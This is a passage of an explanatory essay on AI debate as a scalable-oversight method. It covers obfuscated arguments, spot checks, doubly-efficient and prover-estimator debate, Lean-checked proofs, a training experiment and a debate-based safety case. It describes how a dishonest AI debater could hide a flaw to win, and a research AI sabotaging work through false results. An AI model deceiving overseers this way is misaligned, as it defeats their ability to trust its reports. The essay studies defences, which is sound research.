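Now suppose the argument fails only if at least 10% of its steps are wrong. If it does fail, each random check has at least a 10% chance of finding a wrong step, so the chance that *n* checks all miss is at most 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For 44 checks, this is just under 1%. In general, if the argument fails only when a fraction *f* of its steps are wrong, a 99% chance of finding one takes

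ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 4.6 / *f* checks.

| Share of steps that must be wrong for the argument to fail | Checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

These numbers don't depend on the argument's length. Forty-four checks work as well for a billion steps as for a thousand. But if only one step in a million is flawed, finding it with 99% probability takes 990,000 checks.

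A survey of 10,000 households is robust in this sense, because a few false answers hardly change the average, but a law isn't, because a few words can change what it does. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving mention Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't realise this. If three sentences in a bill of 2,000 give someone this kind of power, a judge who reads 100 sentences at random has only about a 14% chance of seeing any of them.

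Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) proved in *How to Avoid Debate* that robust arguments don't need a second debater. One of their protocols works roughly as follows.

1. An AI system lists every question that a person would have to answer, along with the answers, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The system can't feasibly change the list afterwards without the judge noticing.
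2. The system proves that these answers lead to the result it claims. A computer can check this proof quickly.
3. The judge picks entries at random, the system reveals them, and a person checks those answers.

Like cross-examination, the fingerprint commits the system to one set of answers. If the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the number of answers a human judge has to check is proportional to 1/ε. (Prover-estimator debate relies on a related condition, stability.) But if the result depends on every answer being right and there is only one system, the judge may have to check all of them.

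Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human errors, but it doesn't make a long conjunctive argument robust against a liar. If 11 people answer each of 1,024 questions, the liar can change the result by falsifying six answers to one question. That is 6 out of 11,264 answers, or about 0.05%, compared with 0.1% when one person answers each question.

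### From NEXP to MA

The NEXP result for cross-examination suggested that debate could settle a question whenever a human-understandable argument existed, even an exponentially long one. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computation the result assumes. They hoped a model would have "clever representations", compact ways of thinking about problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain to a person. For example, mathematicians can count the primes in a range without testing every number. A debater with such a shortcut could tell which part of a long argument was wrong and explain only that part to the judge.

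Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope because a liar can choose an argument on which the honest debater's shortcuts don't work. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the range of problems debate can decide from NEXP to MA, where a judge checks one written proof using random choices.

The written proof corresponds to the debater's full argument, and the random choices correspond to spot checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a version of MA in which the checker can also ask a person yes-or-no questions.

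A debate of 100 rounds can follow a single path through an argument with 2<sup>100</sup> leaves, but a debater limited to a trillion steps can write out only about 2<sup>40</sup> leaves.

Barnes and Christiano admitted that complaining about MA might seem academic, but they thought the limit had caused serious problems in their experiments with people. They also believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more positive about the questions that remain, which they consider arguably the most important for safety because they include the case where a model proposes a plan and argues step by step that it will work. How much the restriction matters in practice therefore depends on how often a model can write out such an argument in full.

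### Writing everything down first

A commenter on the December writeup suggested having the debaters each write a detailed argument, in language the judge can understand, before the debate. Each would read the other's argument and could then quote short passages from it. The honest debater could quote a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and the dishonest debater would have to reply with the sentences that supported it.

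Barnes answered that this works only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down. The time needed grows with the length of the argument, whereas the original hope was for a short debate about an exponentially large tree. She still thought it was a good suggestion, close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved a theorem based on a similar idea in 2023, for a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step, the other disputes one, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. The first debater wins if the step is right, and otherwise the second wins.

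Let *T* be the number of steps needed to solve the problem and *l* the length of a question put to a person. The resource requirements, leaving out constant factors, are as follows.

| | How the cost grows | Example: a million steps, questions of 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the honest debater | *T* log *T* | 20 million operations |
| Work for the judge | *l* log *T* | 10,000 operations |
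| Questions to a person | Doesn't grow | At most one |

The name "doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do only a modest amount of work. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone, and it wins even if the liar has unlimited computation.

Recursion can't conceal a flaw here, because the honest debater can compare every step with its own work and then choose which one to challenge. The critic of a bill drafted by someone like Moses can read all 2,000 sentences and show the judge the one that matters. With a second debater, the judge can therefore handle fragile arguments with little effort, which isn't possible when checking a single system at random.

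The protocol also handles the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. The honest debater can write out the test that shows it isn't, which takes about 2,000 squarings of numbers with up to 617 digits. With long multiplication, that comes to almost 800 million single-digit products, plus similar work for the remainders. A computer can write this down, and if the liar disputes a step, the judge has to check only a tiny piece of arithmetic. The liar can't write out its case that the number is prime, because that would mean trying about 10<sup>308</sup> possible factors.

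Human judgements are less predictable than arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about whether a study has such a flaw, so the model states how likely a person is to see one, say 75%. If the other debater objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

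This version can need a very large number of raters. The number grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, where *K* measures how much small errors in the stated probabilities can change the final result. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because it tests whether the stated probability is off by at least 1 in 600. That is fine for a proof about how the required resources grow, but a practical version would have to accept less precision.

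### When the readable version is too long

The theorem requires a written argument in which a person could judge every step, and the debaters must be able to predict those judgements. A model's own reasoning may be much shorter than any such argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, but a justification of the rule that people could check would be about as long as the data itself.

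They note that the gap should have some limit. Human judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists generally expect that one kind of computer can imitate another with only a polynomial increase in steps. But a polynomial increase can still be far too large. If a model reasons in a million steps and each takes a million steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a trillion steps.

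Explaining only the part in dispute takes two million steps instead of a trillion, but it brings obfuscated arguments back. The model writes down its own million steps, the critic picks one, and the model expands only that one into a million readable steps. The critic then picks one of these for the judge to check. The model can still give definite answers at steps where the truthful answer is "I don't know", so that one answer is wrong and neither debater can tell which. The critic would have to expand every step to find it, which again takes a trillion steps.

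Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids the problem by allowing only arguments that a debater can write out in full. In slides presenting the protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as future work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, there is an alternative to debate for very long arguments. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

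The proof is a very long conjunctive argument, since one invalid step could invalidate it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checking program accepted all 1,468,418 of the proof's declarations (its definitions and proved statements). If one declaration were wrong, checking 100 at random would find it only about once in 15,000 attempts. Checking all of them took one program 28 minutes and another less than four. Nobody had to argue against the proof, and its correctness doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote it was honest.

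People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

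Lean would reject any proof of that false version, but it accepts a valid proof of a true statement even if that statement isn't the one the reader had in mind. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long and uses definitions that experts had already checked.

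The checking programs can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. The communities therefore used several independent checkers for the Riemann proof. Two of them, including one that Breitner wrote, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

Writing out a whole argument in this form has become much easier. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A rule that accepts only fully written arguments now excludes much less of mathematics than it would have in 2020.

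### Steps that only people can judge

Lean can't determine whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, because it accepts only steps that follow fixed rules, and nobody has written down complete rules for judging studies. A model could enter each judgement as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows. People wouldn't have to check the reasoning in between, but they would still have to check the axioms. The Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, but a review of 500 studies might need 500 more, and a single false one could support a wrong conclusion.

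Random checks run into a similar difficulty. Computer scientists can rewrite a fragile mathematical proof so that any errors appear throughout it. According to the PCP theorem, a checker can then get some evidence of whether the proof is valid by reading just three random bits, and can repeat the test to become more certain. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails when steps depend on a black box, such as a person whose judgements no one can express as exact rules.

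The closest substitute for Lean may be a model that imitates a human checker. Barnes and Christiano suggested that, with enough computation to check every step, the debaters could write out their entire arguments and such a model could look for flaws, with no need for a complicated debate. If the model wrongly objected to one sound step in a thousand, it would object to about 64% of sound arguments with 1,024 steps. A person could review these objections, since there would be only about one per argument. Missed flaws are a bigger problem, because a liar needs the model to miss only one and can look for the kinds of steps it misjudges.

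People misjudge some steps too. Irving notes that the theory of debate assumes people would reach a safe answer if they could carry out the whole checking procedure themselves. If a liar finds a false step that people reliably accept, checking every step won't expose it, even if a critic points to it.

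## Second remedy: have the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw

A debater who can't find the flaw in an argument may still know that it has one, and roughly how likely each part is to contain it. The 2020 rules let debaters state such probabilities, but the honest debater could still lose by following the wrong branch. In prover-estimator debate, the side defending the claim has to choose the branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in June 2025 and corrected its main theorem in July 2026.

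One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into pieces. Another, the estimator, says how likely each piece is to be true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong, which is hard without knowing where the flaw is. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, this method doesn't require either side to write out the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't point to a bug but can tell which parts of a program look risky and can ask for tests. If the tests are good, the reviewer can doubt each test a little and still conclude that the program probably works. If the program is so messy that not even its author knows where the bugs are, the reviewer can give it a low probability of working, and the author can't show that this is unreasonable.

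### How a debate runs

Call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no". Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines how they combine, for example that all of them must be true.
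4. Bob gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination, and the rule determines whether the claim comes out true or false.
6. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the next claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. At a leaf, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

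In each round, Alice's reward is

*w* × *a* × (*v* − *p*).

*p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The value of *a* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". If Bob said 30% and Alice said "too low", she gains 0.7*w* if the claim comes out true and loses 0.3*w* if it comes out false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight *w* grows each round, so the judge's verdict at the end counts most.

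This protocol still enforces consistency in two ways. Bob's estimates have to agree from one round to the next, because Alice gains if she can predict which way they will move. Alice has to be consistent at the leaves, because the part of the argument that the judge checks comes from a copy of her that has seen none of the debate. The copy can't tailor its answer to the branch the debate took, just as a copy under cross-examination can't. In the proof, this guarantees that all of Alice's possible answers at the leaves belong to a single argument.

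### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is safe, and her argument depends on ten subclaims all being true. The design is unsafe. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but each seems equally likely to be the false one.

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to choose a subclaim to attack. He would choose a true one nine times in ten, and Alice would win.

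In prover-estimator debate, Bob says there is a 0% chance that the design is safe. He then gives a 10% probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true, but there is no chance that all ten are true. This makes his estimates for the subclaims consistent with his estimate for the design.

Bob needs a joint distribution to say this. If he could give only ten separate probabilities of 90%, and the protocol treated them as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Alice could then say that his original 0% was too low and earn a reward for the inconsistency.

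Alice's other option is to attack one of the 90% estimates. If she says that it is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero. To do better, Alice would have to know something about which subclaim is false.

Splitting the claim further doesn't help Alice. If she divides a 90% subclaim into ten more, Bob can say that there is a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 1% chance for each that it is the only false one, which makes each 99% likely to be true. After another split, the tree has 1,000 leaves, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly lead the judge to a true leaf, but she gains only 0.001 because Bob has already given it a 99.9% chance. She loses 0.999 the one time in a thousand that the leaf is false, so her average gain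 is still zero.

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post explaining the protocol, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the bridge example, Alice could choose the false subclaim, say that Bob's 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes Bob knows whatever Alice knows. If both are the same model, for example, Bob can run a copy of Alice, see which subclaim she would choose, and lower his estimate for it. He said the assumption would fail if Alice were stronger than Bob or a very different model.

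### The same estimates against a true argument

Now suppose the design is safe and all ten subclaims are true. Bob can give the same estimates, 0% for the conclusion and 90% for each subclaim.

| | One subclaim is false | All ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimate for the conclusion | 0%, which is right | 0%, which is wrong by 100 points |
| Bob's estimate for each subclaim | 90%, which is the best either side can do | 90%, which is wrong by 10 points |
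| Contradiction between the two estimates | None | None |
| Alice's average gain from attacking a subclaim | 0 | 0.1 |

When Alice is honest, she gains only a little considering how wrong Bob is about the conclusion. With 1,000 leaves, Bob needs to be wrong by only 0.1 percentage points at each leaf to deny the conclusion completely, so Alice gains 0.001.

This is easy for Bob when the argument is conjunctive, because a small doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. It is harder when most of the evidence can be right even if some of it is wrong.

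### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a stability parameter, ρ. Let *z*\* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and *f* the rule that combines them. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every joint distribution in which each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P[*f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρε.

If Bob is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim, he is wrong by at most ρε about the conclusion. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Li and colleagues point out that this notion of stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can change its output.

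If all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. Bob can be wrong by 10 percentage points about each subclaim and by 100 about the conclusion, as he was about the bridge.

Now suppose the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims to be true, and at least two-thirds of them are. Then ρ is at most 4, however many subclaims there are. For example, if 8 of 12 subclaims are true, at least two of those eight would have to be false for the majority to disappear. If Bob gives each of the eight a 10% chance of being false, the expected number of false ones is 0.8, so the chance that two or more are false is at most 0.8/2, or 40%, which is four times his error about each subclaim. To say the conclusion is certainly false, he would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about one of them, and Alice could attack that estimate.

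The growing rewards ensure that an honest Alice profits from Bob's errors. Suppose Bob's estimate for the current claim is wrong by *e*, and his worst estimate among the subclaims is wrong by *e*′. His subclaim estimates imply a new estimate for the current claim, and stability limits the error in that new estimate to ρ*e*′. Alice therefore gains at least *e* − ρ*e*′ on average, before weighting, by saying whether his original estimate was too high or too low.

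This can be negative if *e*′ is large, but Alice can then take Bob's worst estimate into the next round. If the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, what she gains from *e*′ there covers the ρ*e*′ she may have lost. If she splits a claim *d* times and the final verdict has a weight of 1, the terms cancel over the whole debate and leave her with at least *e*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

For three splits and ρ = 4, the guaranteed amount is *e*/64. If the starting reward is also worth 1/64, an honest Alice gets at least 1/64, or about 0.016, whether or not Bob tells the truth. But if she uses a conjunctive argument with ten subclaims at each split, Bob loses only 0.001 by denying the conclusion, so he does better by denying it even if he knows the argument is right.

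Increasing the rewards tenfold each round would fix this by lowering the starting reward to 1/1,000. But Alice would then gain at most 1/1,000 from honesty, which is also the chance of finding a single flaw by picking one of the 1,000 leaves at random. The protocol can therefore handle short conjunctive arguments, but it has no advantage over random checks for long ones.

### The theorem and its costs

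The theorem concerns questions of length *n* for which the full argument has about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps, where *c* is a fixed number. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can break the question down in a stable way and can answer every subclaim correctly. By being honest, she can then guarantee an average reward close to 1/*n*, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to about P/*n* + η, where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and neither side can answer her subclaims.

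The reward gap, the difference between Alice's reward for being right and her reward for being wrong, is about 1/*n* when η is small. In ordinary recursive debate, the gap would be about 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> if Bob had to choose branches at random. For a question of length 1,000 and an argument with a million steps, the protocol increases the gap from one in a million to one in a thousand. Developers would then need roughly a thousand debates instead of a million to get a useful training signal.

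To get this larger gap, Alice has to split each claim into more than ρ subclaims, so that the number of leaves grows faster than Bob's errors can. But Bob's joint distribution over *q* subclaims has 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations, and the bound on his computation grows in proportion to *q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup>. The following figures are for an argument with about a million leaves and ρ = 4, omitting the other factors in the bound.

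| Subclaims per split (*q*) | Splits needed | Approximate reward gap (1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>) | *q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 in a million | 16,384 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 11 billion |
| 16 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4.5 quadrillion |

These are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained model might need far less computation to give good estimates. For a fixed *q*, the computation needed also doesn't grow with the number of leaves the way it does for writing out the whole argument. But the theorem guarantees efficiency only when each claim has few subclaims.

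Soundness holds on average over many questions, so Alice can't expect to profit from being wrong, but the judge may still reward a wrong answer in a particular debate. To show what this means for training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the debate as a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. At equilibrium, Alice answers almost every question correctly, provided that nearly all the questions have stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer.

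### A good estimator exists, but the proof can't build it

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by correcting them repeatedly. It starts by treating every combination of subclaims as equally likely. If Alice can use what she knows to tell the estimates apart from the true answers, the proof adjusts them slightly to remove her advantage. For example, if she can profit by saying that Bob is too pessimistic about welds, it raises his estimates for claims about welds.

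A standard result about learning algorithms shows that reducing Alice's advantage to δ takes at most about 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup> corrections. Each correction uses something Alice can already compute, so the finished Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. His estimates may still be wrong about individual subclaims, but Alice can't exploit the errors to gain an advantage of more than δ.

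Each correction also requires the true answers, and finding them may take exponentially more computation than either debater has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the algorithm "cannot be run". They use it to prove that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the proof gives no practical way to find one. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator using only the rewards from debates.

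### The mistake in the 2025 version

The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

The 2025 definition used Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his estimates for each subclaim given the outcomes of the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses his marginal probabilities, which are his estimates for each subclaim on its own and can be very different from the conditional ones.

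Suppose that ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs a majority of them to be true. Bob gives a 10% chance that exactly the first five are false, a 10% chance that exactly the last five are false, and an 80% chance that all ten are true. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is off by 10 points. But he gives the conclusion a 20% chance of failing, which is twice his error on any one subclaim.

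The 2025 definition of a small error excluded these estimates. Bob is certain that the second subclaim is false if the first one is, so that conditional probability is wrong by 100 points. If none of his conditional probabilities were wrong by more than 10 points, the conclusion would have at most a 0.16% chance of failing. The old definition therefore made a majority vote look far more stable than the new one does.

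The 2025 theorem also required errors to shrink at each level, so that the error in a conclusion was at most half the largest error in its subclaims. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of ρ but has a smaller reward gap. The bound on Bob's computation also rose, from *q* · 2<sup>2*q*</sup> to *q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, again leaving out other factors. For ten subclaims, this is from about 10 million to 11 billion.

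### Where stable arguments might come from

The theorem helps only if true conclusions have stable arguments. In the 2025 version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argued that arguments can be stable if enough independent evidence supports every human judgement in them. They replaced each judgement with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence and repeated the voting at every level, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

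This can require a lot of evidence. If each vote uses five independent versions of the argument below it, five levels of voting require 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 pieces of evidence for each original judgement.

The evidence also has to be independent. If three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If their errors all come from the same faulty instrument, the majority could be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge more questions of the same kind can't establish independence, and that someone has to know how the evidence was produced. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalise this problem.

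Alice also has to know the answers to the subclaims. Irving explained that without this condition, it would be easy to make almost any problem look stable by rewriting it in an algebraic form with many redundant pieces. The rewritten problem would formally have plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might be unable to work out what any of it showed.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also thought the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, though the July 2026 version still has it.

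Her main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Prover-estimator debate rejects obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects honest ones that are unstable.

The factoring example shows both results. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor in either of two ranges. Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice can't tell which range it is in, so she gains nothing. But if Alice honestly claims that the number is not prime, and presents a primality test as a series of steps that must all be right, Bob can assign a small probability of error to each step and deny the result. Doubly-efficient debate could settle this case, but not one whose argument is too long to write out.

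When someone asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes replied that the 2025 definition excluded arguments where errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The corrected definition is more flexible, but "all must be true" still has the highest possible ρ for a given number of subclaims. Barnes also said that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is dishonest. The reward gap supports her point, because an unstable argument with ten leaves can give a stronger signal than a stable one with a million.

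Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An honest Alice may fail to win with an unstable argument, but a dishonest Alice still can't expect to benefit from one. The honest Alice also needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many others are unstable, and training should teach her to look for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on combining many imprecise judgements very precisely.

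This is a good reason to reject a chain of 1,000 uncertain human judgements. It is a weaker reason to reject a long calculation or mathematical proof, where each step can be nearly certain and people rightly trust the result. The claim about safety also depends on what developers do when the protocol fails. If Alice gets almost no reward whether her answers are true or false, training gives her little reason to be honest about those questions. Developers can notice this because her average reward will be below the level the theorem predicts for honest answers, but they then have to stop relying on her.

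Barnes doesn't dispute what the theorem proves, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say themselves that it doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried about judges with a predictable bias, such as tending to think that anything negative is improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge will see. Bob could try to predict the judge's biased answers, but those may be inconsistent with each other, which Alice could exploit. If he gave consistent estimates instead, she could exploit the judge's disagreement with them. Irving accepted that this was a serious problem.

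### A first attempt at training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an attempt at Harvard to train language models with this protocol. The experiment used Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge at the leaves.

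In every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts. In every fifth iteration, they also used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from the original model during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models didn't show clear progress either, and the largest took four days for 120 iterations.

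A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim well, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had the passage. If the subclaims have little to do with the original claim, even perfect estimates for them don't show whether it is true.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what models learn through this kind of training. Their results are consistent with that, but a simpler explanation is that the models were too weak to play the game. They list the small models, noisy verdicts and lack of a direct reward for splitting claims sensibly as limitations. They also trained the estimator on the stronger models' verdicts about its subclaims, whereas in the published protocol Bob learns only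 from the rewards in the debate.

The experiment didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, nobody planted hidden flaws, and Guan and Hou didn't measure whether the prover used any. They recommend getting reliable verdicts, coherent subclaims and an accurate estimator before testing the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back something like a research paper. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

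The sketch relies on four claims. Debate training has taught the system to play the game well. A system that plays well is right in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment. Finally, the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which simulated human judges check every branch of the argument. They assume that this procedure would usually reach the truth, and debate is meant to reach the same answers with much less work. If a liar can win with an obfuscated argument, debate gives a different answer from the full procedure, which would have found the flaw. "No obfuscated arguments" is therefore one of the sketch's key assumptions, and Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate to satisfy it.

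Buhl and colleagues wrote the safety case sketch in May 2025, shortly before the first version of the protocol appeared with its incorrect theorem. A finished safety case would include a proof that debate approximates the full procedure, so an error in that proof would weaken the whole case. The correction repairs the theorem, but it doesn't show that the questions a research system faces have stable arguments. The sketch has a place for evidence of stability, which Buhl and colleagues left blank because they weren't sure how to support the claim.

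The protocol doesn't answer questions that have no stable argument. This is acceptable if such questions are rare. If most research questions lack a stable argument, the company will have a safe method that it can seldom use, and may be tempted to trust the system's answers anyway.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't prevent a prover from using one term in different senses in different subclaims. The copy of Alice at the end of the debate gives consistent answers at the leaves, but it doesn't explain what she meant by the words in the subclaims above them. They hoped that a future protocol could combine the two methods. Another gap they identify is that people and models may know some things only from having seen many examples, and be unable to argue for them step by step.

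## Third remedy: rely on what models have learned from data

The first two remedies don't help with knowledge that nobody can set out as an argument. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate checks knowledge of the first kind. A physicist who sees at once that an approach will go wrong may be generalising from hundreds of similar problems, and may have no proof that a layperson could follow.

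If the hypothesis is right, no change to the rules of debate will recover this knowledge, and the judge needs some other reason to trust it. Barnes and Christiano were considering "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation, which is meant to put what models learn from data into a form that people can read, so that the judge can use it too.

### Evidence too thin to debate

In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano imagines a language model that has learned from large amounts of English and Klingon text but no translations. It becomes fluent in both languages, so in some sense it knows what many Klingon words mean. Two debaters disagree about whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success".

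Suppose the word appears in 1,000 phrases, and each phrase is 1% more likely to occur if "great success" is right. If the phrases are independent, together they favour "great success" by 1.01<sup>1000</sup>, or about 21,000 to 1. But a judge who starts out undecided should be only 50.2% sure after reading one phrase and 73% sure after reading 100.

The debaters would also have to agree on what the other words in each phrase mean, which may be just as hard. And the model may not remember the phrases.

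More knowledgeable judges would help only with what someone already knows. Christiano expects models to discover things that nobody knows, for example by writing code and learning what works. If a model predicts by intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, users who ignore it may fall behind their competitors, but those who follow it can judge the model only by measured results, which may leave out things they care about.

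### How imitative generalisation works

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of Christiano's idea using photos of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photos happen to be on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A neural network might learn that lots of white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky". Even people who know nothing about dog breeds would find that an unlikely definition of a husky.

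Imitative generalisation uses their judgement as follows.

1. Researchers search through possible instructions, *z*, for labelling the photos.
2. People say how plausible each set of instructions is before seeing the labelled photos. This is the prior, P(*z*).
3. People then assume that the instructions are right and say how likely each known label is for its photo.
4. The researchers keep the instructions with the highest score, log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *x* is a photo, *y* is its known label and the sum covers all the labelled photos.
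5. People use these instructions to label a random sample of the new photos.
6. A model learns to imitate those people and labels the rest.

The search needs far more judgements than people could make, so models learn to imitate them in steps 2 and 3 as well.

Suppose there are 20 labelled photos and three candidate instructions. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Instructions | Prior | Probability people give each correct label | Score |
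|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 95% | −5.6 |
| A husky is any dog standing on snow | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | −11.7 |
| A husky is a small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | 50% | −18.5 |

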